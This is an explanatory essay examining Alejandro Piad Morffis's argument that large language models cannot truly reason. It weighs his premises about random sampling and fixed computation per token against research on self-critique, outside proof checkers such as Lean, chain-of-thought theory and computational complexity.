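# Alejandro Piad Morffis's argument that large language models cannot truly reason

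## Who Piad Morffis is and what he claims about language models

Alejandro Piad Morffis is a computer scientist who writes a newsletter about computing and artificial intelligence. In his essay "Why Large Language Models Cannot (Still) Actually Reason", he argues that large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, imitate reasoning without doing it, because they choose their words by chance and use a fixed amount of computation for each one. Others have made similar arguments, and many researchers reject them. His version is convenient to examine because it starts from how the models work rather than from a collection of their mistakes.

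His research is mostly about extracting structured knowledge from text. The ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on language processing, lists papers under Alejandro Piad-Morffis from 2019 to 2025. They include a scheme for annotating Spanish clinical text, a study of the COVID-19 research literature, and AutoGOAL, a Python framework that searches for good solutions to a given machine-learning task. Some combine neural networks with explicit knowledge or rules. In a 2019 paper, he and his co-authors built facts from a knowledge base into a neural network, and in a 2025 paper, they used a small rule system to choose the analyses that guide language models in designing a database. He also writes a newsletter of essays, tutorials and comment on computer science, which the directory Reletter lists as Mostly Harmless Ideas. By September 2025 he was publishing it as The Computist Journal.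 Its tutorials included how to build chatbots and a search assistant, so he builds things with the models his argument is about.

### How a language model produces text

Developers train a large language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it runs once through the layers of its network, called a forward pass, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*.

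Suppose the text so far is "Ana is older than Ben. Ben is older than Carla. The youngest is". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are only three possible next tokens, and the forward pass gives them invented scores of 5.0 for "Carla", 2.5 for "Ben" and 1.2 for "Ana". The exponentials are about 148.4, 12.2 and 3.3, which add up to 163.9, so the probabilities are roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The program running the model then usually samples, which means it draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, so it draws "Carla" about nine times in ten. It adds the token to the text, runs the network again on the longer text to get the next token, and repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end.

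If the model samples "Ben", the next forward pass starts from a text in which the youngest is Ben. The basic procedure does not erase the word, although the model may write a correction later.

A user can also ask the model to write out intermediate steps first, called a chain of thought. Here the model might write "Carla is younger than Ben, and Ben is younger than Ana" before it answers. Later forward passes take those words as input along with the question, which may well raise the probability of "Carla". Writing the steps also adds a dozen or so forward passes before the answer. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of what developers now call reasoning models. Developers train these language models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, so that they write a long chain of thought without being asked.

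This small example shows both of Piad Morffis's reasons. The model draws the next token at random, and the fixed computation is the forward pass, which runs through the same layers whether that token is a comma or the answer to the whole problem.

### The argument of the essay

This account of the essay rests on the summary at daily.dev, a site that collects articles for programmers, so the phrasing of the premises is the summary's and may be blunter than his own. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

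1. A language model's output is stochastic, meaning that chance plays a part in it.
2. A language model has a fixed computational capacity. That makes it in essence a very large finite automaton (an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and no further memory) and not a Turing-complete system (one able to carry out any algorithm, given enough time and memory).
3. Consistent, open-ended reasoning needs more than a system with those two properties can supply.
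4. The known remedies do not remove either property.
5. So language models produce coherent text that mimics human reasoning, and they often fail on complex tasks that call for deep logical deduction.

Steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 are nearly explicit in the summary. Step 3 is a reconstruction, but the conclusion does not follow without it, and most of the dispute is about whether it is true. Someone can accept that models sample their tokens and still deny that sampling rules out reasoning.

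On step 4, Piad Morffis considers chain of thought, self-critique, and external tools as remedies. In self-critique, the user has the model check its own answer and revise it. He finds chain of thought and self-critique promising but insufficient. He takes a slightly more favorable view of external tools, such as a calculator or a program that runs code, which he thinks can help, though the problem of chance remains. This is presumably because a calculator returns the right product only if the model calls it at the right moment and enters the right numbers, and the model does both by sampling tokens.

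The date of Piad Morffis's essay matters quite a lot, but it is uncertain, and the daily.dev entry doesn't give one. The remedies the entry lists were already being applied to ordinary language models before September 2024, and it doesn't mention models trained to reason at length. This makes it somewhat more likely that he wrote the essay before then, but the evidence is weak because a short summary can easily leave out a section. If he did write it earlier, then when he concluded that chain of thought falls short, he was judging a prompting technique that is weaker than the reasoning models developers now sell. His premises would still apply to those models, since they also produce text one token and one forward pass at a time.

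### What "cannot reason" could mean

People who say that language models cannot reason may mean any of three things, and evidence that would settle one of them would do little to settle the others.

- **Unreliability:** models reason, or do something like it, but they make mistakes that a competent reasoner would not make, and nobody can count on them for a long deduction. Error rates bear on this directly.
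- **Limits:** there is some class of problems that no language model can solve in full, however good its training. This is a mathematical claim, and a proof about the architecture would settle it. A high test score would not, because any test contains finitely many problems.
- **Imitation:** what a model does is not reasoning even when the answer is right. Here neither scores nor theorems are enough, and everything turns on what the word means and on what goes on inside the model.

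One of the claims can be true when another is false. A tired student doing long division is unreliable, but nobody doubts that the student is reasoning. A pocket calculator is very reliable at arithmetic but can do nothing else. A student who has memorised the answer key gets full marks without working anything out.

Going by the summary, Piad Morffis argues for the first two claims. "Stochastic" supports unreliability, and "finite automaton" supports limits. His target, consistent and open-ended reasoning, combines the two, since consistency concerns reliability and open-endedness concerns which problems a model can solve. He also makes the imitation claim, in the word "actually" in his title and in the description of models as mimicking human reasoning, but it doesn't follow from either the stochastic or the finite-automaton premise. A process that involves chance could still be reasoning,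 even if sloppy, and a machine with a limited range could reason perfectly well within that range. To conclude that what models do is not reasoning, he needs a definition of reasoning that excludes any process without a guarantee of correctness. He could then call the model's work pattern completion, which means continuing a text by its likeness to the training text without applying rules that guarantee the result.

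Piad Morffis comes closest to such a definition of reasoning in a different essay, *Are brains and computers alike?*, published in July 2024. He distinguishes two views of the mind, using labels that he says are his own. Weak computationalism is the view that all cognition, including problem-solving and reasoning, is an advanced form of computing, "irrespective of whether there is a sentient being in there". Strong computationalism adds that consciousness is computation as well. On the weak view, a system reasons if it carries out the right computation, even if it feels or experiences nothing. Piad Morffis explains these views more than he endorses them, and he ends the essay undecided about whether the brain is a computer, so this is a working definition at best.

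This definition is awkward for the imitation claim. Both views belong to functionalism, which he describes as the theory that a mental process is fully characterised by what it does, so that two mechanisms performing exactly the same functions are the same. A functionalist can hardly say that a system gets every problem of a kind right, including new ones, and yet only pretends to reason. The student with the answer key is not a counterexample, because that student would fail a new problem at once. If imitation always leads eventually to failure on new problems, then the imitation claim reduces to one of the other two, and people can test it.

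Other passages in the same essay point the other way. Piad Morffis retells the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book and understands none of them. Searle meant it to show that handling symbols, however well, never amounts to understanding them. The usual reply is that the man, the book and the room together understand Chinese even if no part of them does. Piad Morffis calls Searle's attack "pretty strong" and finds the reply unconvincing. He also writes that it is evident to all experts that ChatGPT only manipulates vectors (lists of numbers), with no real mind inside that understands anything. That overstates the agreement among experts, who still argue about it. His claim is also about understanding, and on the weak view, which holds that reasoning doesn't require a sentient being, ChatGPT could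 lack such a mind and still reason.

So the fairest reading is probably that he argues for unreliability and limits, and asserts imitation.

### Other machines, and later models

None of this commits him to the view that machines in general cannot reason. He discussed that broader question in July 2023 in "Can Machines Think?", an essay on Alan Turing's 1950 paper, and returned to it in "Are brains and computers alike?". In the later essay, he sees no reason in principle why people could not build a silicon computer that perfectly mimics the physical processes of a brain. He adds that pointing to differences between brains and today's computers proves nothing about computers in general, because a finite set of negative examples cannot establish a general negative.

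By the same rule, a list of puzzles that ChatGPT got wrong could show only that this model did not reason on those occasions, not that language models *cannot* reason. To show that they cannot, Piad Morffis needs premises about how all such models work, and his premises about chance and fixed computation are of that type. If those premises do not hold, he cannot use the list of failures to support his conclusion instead.

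The "(Still)" in his title also softens the claim by limiting it to the models of the time. That fits the attitude he set out in *The Techno-Pragmatist Manifesto* in December 2023. There he rejects both the pessimists who expect technology to bring collapse and the optimists who expect markets to sort everything out, and he commits himself to empirical validation and to the "unending, tireless reevaluation" of his position on any particular technology. That is a reasonable standard for judging the essay, given how much the models have changed since he wrote it. But the title fits poorly with his premises. If the trouble lies in sampling and in the forward pass, better training will not fix it, and "still" should mean until someone builds a different kind of system.

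His most recent piece on the subject is "The Four Fallacies of Modern AI", from September 2025. The fallacies come from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's 2021 paper "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think". One is the belief that progress on narrow tasks lies on a continuous path to general intelligence. Another is that the tasks that are easy for people are also easy for machines, and likewise for hard ones. Mitchell also warns against "wishful mnemonics", names borrowed from human psychology that lead people to credit a program with more than it does. The last fallacy is the assumption that intelligence is entirely in the brain and doesn't need a body.

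Wishful mnemonics are the fallacy closest to the argument about reasoning, because "reasoning model" may be one of them. OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in the blog post *How do LLMs reason?*, describes such models as ones that "think before they answer". The blogger replies that they don't think and merely generate more text. Whether the name is wishful depends on whether the models reason, so the fallacy can't be used to show that they don't, but it is a reason not to conclude from the name that they do.

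Piad Morffis subtitled the essay "And Why Believing in Them Hinders Progress", which reads as a complaint about how people think about AI from someone who wants the field to advance. No 2026 essay has been found in which he revises or repeats the argument that language models cannot reason.

His practical advice is fairly modest. He urges caution in interpreting the apparent reasoning of language models, according to daily.dev, but does not tell people to stop using them. In August 2025 Piad Morffis published a guide to using AI to "augment, not automate" one's writing, which keeps a person in charge of the result. In *The Techno-Pragmatist Manifesto* he accepts that society should discourage or even forbid particular applications if there is sufficient evidence that they do harm. His July 2025 essay "Forget AGI, Let's Aim for General-Purpose AI Instead" argues against pursuing artificial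 general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual ability. He offers the general-purpose goal as a level-headed alternative to what he calls Silicon Valley's grand narrative. A tool can be useful across many tasks without meeting his standard of reasoning, as long as the people using it know where it is likely to fail.

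## Whether a system that chooses words by chance can reason

Piad Morffis's premise about chance needs several more steps before it reaches his conclusion, and the summary at daily.dev leaves them out. Filled in, the argument is probably something like this:

1. A deduction is valid only if every step follows from what came before.
2. A language model draws each step at random from a set of probabilities.
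3. Some of that probability always falls on steps that do not follow.
4. So nothing in the procedure guarantees that the conclusion follows.
5. A system that cannot guarantee its conclusions does not reason consistently.

Only the claim about random draws is plainly his, and the rest of the argument is a reconstruction. Most of it is hard to dispute. Reasoning is valid, by definition, only if every step follows. The softmax formula gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, because an exponential is never zero, so some probability always falls on bad steps. Programs that run the models often discard the least likely tokens before drawing, but this can leave wrong tokens in place, because a wrong token can be quite likely.

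The argument is weakest where it moves from "no guarantee" to "does not reason consistently". Whether that inference holds depends on how often the model makes mistakes and whether anything catches them. Chance by itself does no harm when there are several valid next steps, since a model that picks randomly among them still takes a valid step.

Others also conclude from how the models work that they cannot truly reason. The word "Ever" in the title of Cheng (2025), *Why Cannot Large Language Models Ever Make True Correct Reasoning?*, suggests a permanent limit, while "(Still)" in Piad Morffis's title leaves open the possibility of change.

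### How errors add up

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the other steps, its chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. The best reason to take the argument seriously is that an error rate that looks negligible in a short answer makes a long proof likely to contain a mistake.

Adding a checker can raise the chance that all 100 steps are right to about 99%, even though the model draws its tokens just as randomly as before. In this example, the checker passes every right step and catches 99% of the wrong ones, and the model tries again whenever the checker rejects a step. On each attempt, the model produces a right step with probability 0.99 and a wrong step that the checker misses with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Of the steps that pass, 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.0001), or about 99.99%,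 are right, and the chance that all 100 are right is 0.9999^100, or about 0.99.

Both figures assume that mistakes are independent. If they aren't, the true figures could be higher or lower. Suppose the model makes no mistakes on nine problems in ten and gets each step wrong 10% of the time on the tenth. Its average accuracy is still 99% per step, but it completes about 90% of the problems without a mistake. Or suppose that every problem has 99 routine steps, which the model gets right, and one that needs an idea it never produces. Its average accuracy is again 99%, but it never completes a problem. Average accuracy per step is therefore not enough to predict how a model will do on long deductions. The calculation also gives the chance of a chain with no mistakes, which is lower than the chance of a right answer if the model sometimes corrects a mistake.

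The checker must also be independent of the model. If it shares some of the model's misconceptions, so that it passes half of the wrong steps and catches 99% of the other half, the chance that every step is right falls from 99% to about 60%.

### Errors without chance, and chance without errors

A model's temperature controls how strongly its random sampling favours likely tokens. Setting it to zero removes the randomness, so the program always takes the most likely token. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran two models this way on 200 questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo got 91.5% right and Meta's Llama-2 got 62%, so Llama-2 failed more than a third of the questions without any random sampling. If the forward pass gives a wrong token the highest score, a model at temperature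 zero will choose that token every time.

A method that uses chance can also be very reliable. Cryptographic software needs large prime numbers and commonly checks candidates with the randomised Miller-Rabin test. In each round, the program picks a random number and uses it to run a check that every prime passes. A composite number (one with smaller factors) passes a round with probability at most 1/4, so it passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most (1/4)²⁰, less than one in a trillion. Computer scientists accept this as a sound test for primes even though it draws numbers at random.

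Piad Morffis could fairly reply that mathematicians have proved the 1/4 bound for every odd composite number, while nobody has proved a comparable bound for a language model's answers to questions in general. The 1/4 bound holds for all these numbers because only an unlucky draw can cause an error. A language model's errors come largely from the scores, and a second run draws from the same scores. If a model gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time, the majority answer over a hundred runs will almost certainly be wrong.

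Experiments with voting fit this. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 each GSM8K question several times and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 76.7% with one answer to 88.2% with nine. But Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, found that voting over 15 answers did not help GPT-4 on a graph-colouring puzzle. Accuracy was 14% with voting and 16% with a single answer. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but voting seems to help when the model is already usually right.

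The argument is stronger if it doesn't rely on chance. The objection should be that nobody can bound the error of a language model's steps, which is true at every temperature setting, including zero.

This version also applies to people, since nobody can bound the error of their steps either. Mathematicians publish proofs with mistakes in them, but they were still reasoning when they made those mistakes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, considers a similar objection in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He grants that many people fail at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, when it has eight discs, but replies that this is why people invented computers. It is fair to demand that a machine do better, but falling short doesn't show that a machine, or a person, isn't reasoning.

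### Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval"

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who studies planning, proposes a test for telling reasoning from guessing that people can pass. In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, he writes that finding a shortcut by pattern counts as reasoning only if one can also establish from first principles that the hunch is correct. By this test, a mathematician who guesses a result and then proves it has reasoned, however the guess arose. He argues that language models only guess, which he calls "universal approximate retrieval". The term means roughly that a model produces something close to its training data, with no procedure to ensure that the result is correct.

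His evidence comes from Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about restacking blocks into a given arrangement. GPT-4 produced correct plans about 30% of the time. When Kambhampati's group changed the names of the objects and actions but kept the logic the same, GPT-4 did far worse, while ordinary planning programs still solved the problems easily. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 problems with the usual names and 4 of 100 with the changed ones.

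This is quite strong evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar wording. Odd names would probably slow people down too, but someone who had worked out a method for stacking blocks should not see their success rate fall by nine-tenths because of them. Kambhampati argues less convincingly that further training on planning problems would merely turn planning into retrieval. If he attributes good scores to memory and bad scores to inability, no score could count against him. The renaming test avoids this problem, because a model that did equally well with new names would be evidence against his view.

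Approximate retrieval is a better objection than chance, since it would apply even to a model that never sampled. It also gives a reason to doubt that a model can improve by checking its own answers. People who expect this to work often assume that checking is easier than solving, as it is for an ordinary algorithm on many problems. Checking a finished sudoku, for example, takes much less work than solving one. Kambhampati replies that this difference is irrelevant to a system that retrieves its verdicts in the same way as its answers.

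### Models that check their own work

The summary of Piad Morffis's essay doesn't include his reason for finding self-critique insufficient, but the natural one is that the model has the same faults when it checks an answer as when it writes one.

Stechly and colleagues tested this on GPT-4. One task was to colour the points of 100 small graphs so that no two connected points in a graph shared a colour. GPT-4 proposed a colouring, and they asked it in a separate query whether the colouring was correct. If it found fault, they added its criticism to the record of earlier attempts and asked for another colouring, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 16 of the 100 graphs when it answered once, and 2 when it criticised itself. It solved 38 when a short, provably correct program checked its colourings instead.

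GPT-4 was very bad at checking graph colourings. It rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones, often citing connections that were not in the graph, and approved 25 of the 382 incorrect ones. Only 5 of the 30 colourings it approved were correct, or one in six. Nearly one in four of all the colourings were correct, so one that GPT-4 approved was slightly less likely to be correct than one picked at random.

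A checker helps only if it passes right answers more often than wrong ones. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 passed 85% of the correct plans and 19% of the incorrect ones, and self-critique raised its score from 40 to 55. So self-critique helped on at least one task even in 2024, though a correct outside checker did better on every task.

Huang and colleagues found a smaller loss of accuracy on easier problems. They had GPT-4 answer 200 GSM8K questions, review its answers and then answer again. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89% after two rounds. Some earlier studies reported gains, but they used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising, and no answer key is available in ordinary use.

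Nobody had trained these models specifically to check themselves, and results have changed since. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that when researchers planted errors in models' chains of thought and let them continue, every model recovered some of the time. Even ordinary models did so, writing things like "let me double-check that". But planting errors in the models' own reasoning cut their success rates by an average of 61.6 percentage points. That average excludes R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which was the only one that did not get meaningfully worse. One model is thin evidence, but the result suggests that training a model to reason at length also teaches it to catch mistakes.

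For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers went on to train a language model specifically to find faults in mathematical proofs, and added a check on whether the faults it reported were real. The added check addresses the failing that made GPT-4 so bad at graph colouring, which was that it rejected good answers for imaginary reasons. The researchers then rewarded the model that writes the proofs for finding and fixing problems in its own work before submitting it. As this model improved, they used more computation for checking, so that they could label harder proofs automatically and train the checker further. They conclude that language models can develop meaningful abilities to evaluate themselves. This contradicts the strong form of Kambhampati's view, which holds that there is no reason to expect a model to check any better than it guesses.

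A checker that is itself a language model does not guarantee correct reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that even the best models make rudimentary reasoning errors, though at a much lower rate than before. They often capture the intended structure of an argument but break the exact rules of a formal proof. The paper attributes this to training that suits smooth, continuous material, such as images and ordinary language, rather than formal logic, where one wrong symbol invalidates a proof. It does not claim that deep learning could never manage formal reasoning well enough.

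### Checking by an outside program

For some kinds of reasoning, a program outside the model can guarantee that the result is valid. Lean, for example, is a programming language for mathematics with a built-in proof checker. A person or an AI system writes a proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules. Barring bugs in that core, an accepted proof is valid even if its author chose the steps at random.

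This answers much of Piad Morffis's worry about tools. A calculator cannot detect that the model entered the wrong numbers, but Lean checks the whole argument. If a chance word choice introduces an error anywhere in the proof, Lean rejects it and the model tries again. Chance then affects only whether the model finds a proof and how long it takes.

Sampling even helps with the search. Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to colour each of 100 graphs up to 25 times, with no criticism between attempts, and stopped when an outside checker accepted an answer. It solved 44 graphs, more than it did in 15 rounds with detailed feedback. Repeating the question worked only because the answers varied, since a model that always chose the most likely token would have given the same wrong colouring 25 times.

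Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question. Suppose a model translates the puzzle about Ana, Ben and Carla and writes "Carla is older than Ben" where the puzzle says Ben is older than Carla. Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong answer, that Ben is the youngest. A person has to read the statement to catch the error, though it is usually much shorter than the proof. Outside mathematics and software there is often no formal statement, and no program can certify a medical diagnosis or a legal argument this way.

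Kambhampati would say that in such a pairing the model supplies ideas and the checker does the reasoning. He recommends building systems this way and calls the design "LLM-Modulo". But a checker only accepts or rejects. If there were ten plausible moves at each of 100 steps, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible proofs, and no practical amount of checking would find the right one among blind guesses. The checker is useful only if the model already gives the right steps a good deal of probability. Retrieval could explain how the model does this when the proof resembles one in the training data, but that explanation is much less convincing when the proof is new.

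## Whether fixed computation per token rules out reasoning

Piad Morffis's other premise is that a forward pass takes about the same amount of computation however hard the question is. This doesn't depend on chance, so it applies equally to a model running at temperature zero. Some problems need more computation as they grow, with no upper limit, so for any given model, some versions of those problems will be too big for one forward pass. This is presumably why he calls language models very large finite automata and not Turing-complete systems.

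A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states according to a fixed table. Two states are enough to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. But no finite automaton can check whether the brackets match in texts of every length, because it would have to remember how many are open, and that number can exceed its number of states. A Turing machine adds a memory, an endless tape that it can read and write. As Jala University's *The Symbolic Machine and the Paradox of Generating Intelligence* explains, a finite set of rules and such a tape are thought to be enough to carry out any procedure that people can describe exactly. A Turing-complete system can compute anything a Turing machine can.

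Jonathan Marcus, who had built AI systems for high-frequency trading, made a similar argument in *LLMs and computation complexity*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. He compares asking a model for the missing word in "the United States of ___" with asking it for the result of applying SHA-1, a standard function that scrambles text into a short code, 500 times in a row to "abc123". The model does the same amount of computation for both. He concludes that it cannot answer the SHA-1 question, because otherwise every problem could be solved in a fixed amount of time.

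A commenter pointed out that this doesn't follow. Applying SHA-1 500 times to one short string is a single task of fixed size, and a big enough network could do it. Jonathan Marcus replied that he hadn't considered this. The commenter cautiously accepted the weaker claim that any particular model fails at some size of problem unless it writes out its working.

### How much one forward pass can do

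A hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about 140 billion operations per token. It does somewhat more when the text is long, because it also compares each token with the earlier ones.

In the logic problem 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that make every clause in a list true. A typical clause is "A or B or not C". With 30 variables there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations of values. Testing each one against 130 clauses takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ checks, roughly the number of operations in one forward pass. With 60 variables and 260 clauses, the same method takes about 3 × 10²⁰ checks, or about two billion times as many.

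But modern solvers work differently. They guess a value, work out what it forces, and when they reach a contradiction, add a new clause that stops them from repeating the mistake. They usually settle a formula with 60 variables in a fraction of a second. So the brute-force figure shows how fast one method's running time grows, not how much computation the problem needs. Jonathan Marcus confuses the two when he asks GPT-4 to find four numbers in a list that add up to a target. He assumes that this takes work proportional to the fourth power of the list's length, but for a program that stores the sums of all pairs, the work is only about proportional to the square.

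The number of layers is a separate limit, and sometimes a much tighter one. Each layer works on the results of the layer before it, so steps that depend on one another have to go in successive layers. SHA-1 has 80 rounds, each of which uses the result of the last, so applying it 500 times takes 40,000 rounds in order. That is less than a million simple operations, a tiny fraction of what a forward pass does. But a model with 70 billion parameters typically has only about 80 layers, far too few to run those rounds in sequence.

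Some tasks that look sequential can be done in parallel. Adding 1,000 numbers one at a time takes 999 steps, but a machine that adds pairs in parallel needs only ten rounds. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for SHA-1 or proved that none exists. Experiments also suggest that depth matters. In *Beyond memorization*, Rodkin, Orel and colleagues (2025) improved networks' sequential reasoning by increasing their effective depth. They used tasks involving cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule.

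### What is proved and what is assumed

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A language model that answers a question immediately runs in polynomial time, because its work grows at most with about the square of the question's length. No such model can therefore solve a problem that provably needs more than polynomial time.

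In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess, generalised to boards of any size, is complete for exponential time. This means every problem solvable in exponential time can be translated efficiently into a question about who wins from some chess position. Some of those problems provably need more than polynomial time, so generalised chess does too.

No such proof exists for 3-SAT. Whether 3-SAT needs more than polynomial time is the P versus NP question, which is still open, though most computer scientists think it does. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons, which it acknowledges are not proofs: many people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed, and a fast one would also solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

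A stronger belief of the same kind turned out to be false in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that there is some constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(*cn*) steps on formulas with *n* variables. OpenAI's model refuted it, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses, the new algorithm takes

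(*n* + *m*)^O(1) × 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))

steps. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(*cn*) for every constant *c*. In Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the company presents another refutation, which an internal research version of its Claude model found. Both companies' results come with Lean proofs. People soon posted simpler arguments, and a month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another simpler refutation.

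Any argument that language models cannot solve 3-SAT because of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has now lost its support, but very little changes in practice. The new running time still grows faster than any polynomial. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, while the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers people already use.

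The bigger problem for Piad Morffis is that these limits apply to more than language models. A commenter on *Many common problems are NP-hard and why that matters for AI* takes them as an upper bound on any future AI system, however intelligent. They also apply to people. No grandmaster can say who wins from every position on a board with a million squares, but nobody concludes from this that grandmasters don't reason. To support his conclusion, Piad Morffis needs a problem that a person with a pencil could solve and a language model could not.

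### Following the cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a list of swaps, such as "swap the second and the fourth". A patient person can follow the list no matter how long it is, and so can a finite automaton with 120 states, one for each possible order of the cups.

A language model that answers at once probably cannot follow the cups. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks in which the calculation for each token can draw on all the earlier ones. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied transformers with a fixed number of layers, inputs of any length, and numbers whose precision in bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They proved that such a transformer, answering at once, can solve only problems that circuits of a fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. Theorists widely believe that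 such circuits cannot follow the cups, but nobody has proved it.

The limit is certain under the stricter assumption that the precision doesn't grow at all, which Zhiyuan Li and colleagues made in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). The circuits that match these transformers are even weaker, and they provably cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones, which the two-state automaton does easily. If anything, "very large finite automaton" overstates what a model can compute when it answers without intermediate steps.

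The main reply to Piad Morffis is that models don't have to answer immediately. Each token in a chain of thought adds a forward pass, so computation grows with the length of the chain. The model can also perform more steps in sequence, because each result it writes feeds into the next one. In the cup example, it can write down the order of the cups after every swap, so each new line takes only one easy step.

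Merrill and Sabharwal made this precise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can do everything finite automata can, including following the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial, transformers can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. Li and colleagues proved a similar result with fixed precision. A chain of *T* steps is enough to evaluate any logic circuit with *T* gates, provided the network's internal vectors grow slightly with the input.

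So a fixed amount of computation per token does not mean a fixed amount per answer. The theorems assume that the context, the text a model can take in at once, can grow as long as necessary. They also assume that the model makes no mistakes and that its parameters suit the problem. They prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

### Whether chain of thought is enough

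Piad Morffis thinks chain of thought is insufficient, but the daily.dev summary gives no reason beyond the limitations themselves. The theorems show that chain of thought is sufficient in principle, so the best argument for his view is probably about what models learn.

One result in his favour comes from researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, whose work anomalydetection reposted on HackerNoon as *Research from Apple and EPFL Explains Why AI Models Can't Truly "Reason" Yet* (2025). They proved that letting a transformer write a long scratchpad, without guidance on what to put there, does not overcome what they call the "local reasoning barrier". This barrier makes some tasks impractical to learn when the answer depends on many parts of the input together. Their example is a task about cycles in a graph, where no small part of the graph reveals the answer. But they also found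 that guidance can help if it breaks the task into easier steps. The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, because developers train them on a great deal of text in which people work through problems step by step.

Leyan Pan and colleagues studied this question using 3-SAT in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024). They proved that a transformer can solve 3-SAT by writing out guesses, deductions and corrections, if its parameters are set for the size of the formula. When they trained transformers on examples of this procedure, the models did well on new kinds of formula of the sizes they had seen, but much less well on longer ones. This is decent evidence that a model can learn a real procedure without learning a version that works at every length.

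Another objection is that writing out the steps is inefficient. Multiplying two 3-by-3 grids of numbers takes 27 multiplications and 18 additions. Jonathan Marcus accepted a commenter's comparison to people, who also get around a small working memory by writing things down, but he estimated that GPT-4 spent tens of trillions of operations writing out the working. He likened this to building a humanoid robot and teaching it to use an abacus. Inefficiency is a good reason to use a calculator, but it isn't evidence that someone doing the calculation by hand isn't reasoning. Inefficiency and accumulating errors do limit how long a chain of steps can be in practice.

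It is also somewhat unclear what the written steps contribute. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that meaningless filler tokens can sometimes work in place of a readable chain of thought. Filler gives the model more forward passes but no intermediate results to read back, so it cannot replace the written order of the cups when a task needs many steps in sequence.

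### A laptop is a finite automaton too

Taken literally, the premise that a language model is a finite automaton is true. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of at most a million tokens can receive at most about 10^5,000,000 different inputs, and at temperature zero each input determines the next token.

But a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory also has finitely many states, roughly 10 to the power of 41 billion, and it can still run algorithms. Brains are presumably finite in the same way. The premise that having finitely many states rules out running an algorithm is therefore too strong.

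Piad Morffis could answer that a laptop's program stays correct when someone adds memory. For example, a program that matches brackets by counting the open ones fails only when the count no longer fits in memory, and with more memory the same program handles longer texts. This is why computer scientists treat laptops as Turing-complete even though their memory is finite. A language model would be like a laptop in this respect if it kept following the same rules when given more room to write.

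At least one large language model can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, when an outer loop supplies its memory. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Dale Schuurmans, Hanjun Dai and Francesco Zanini reduced such a machine to 2,027 simple rules for rewriting text. They found a prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly at temperature zero. The loop fed the model a small piece of a growing text at a time, so the text served as the machine's tape. The model itself stayed finite, as does the rule table in every Turing machine.

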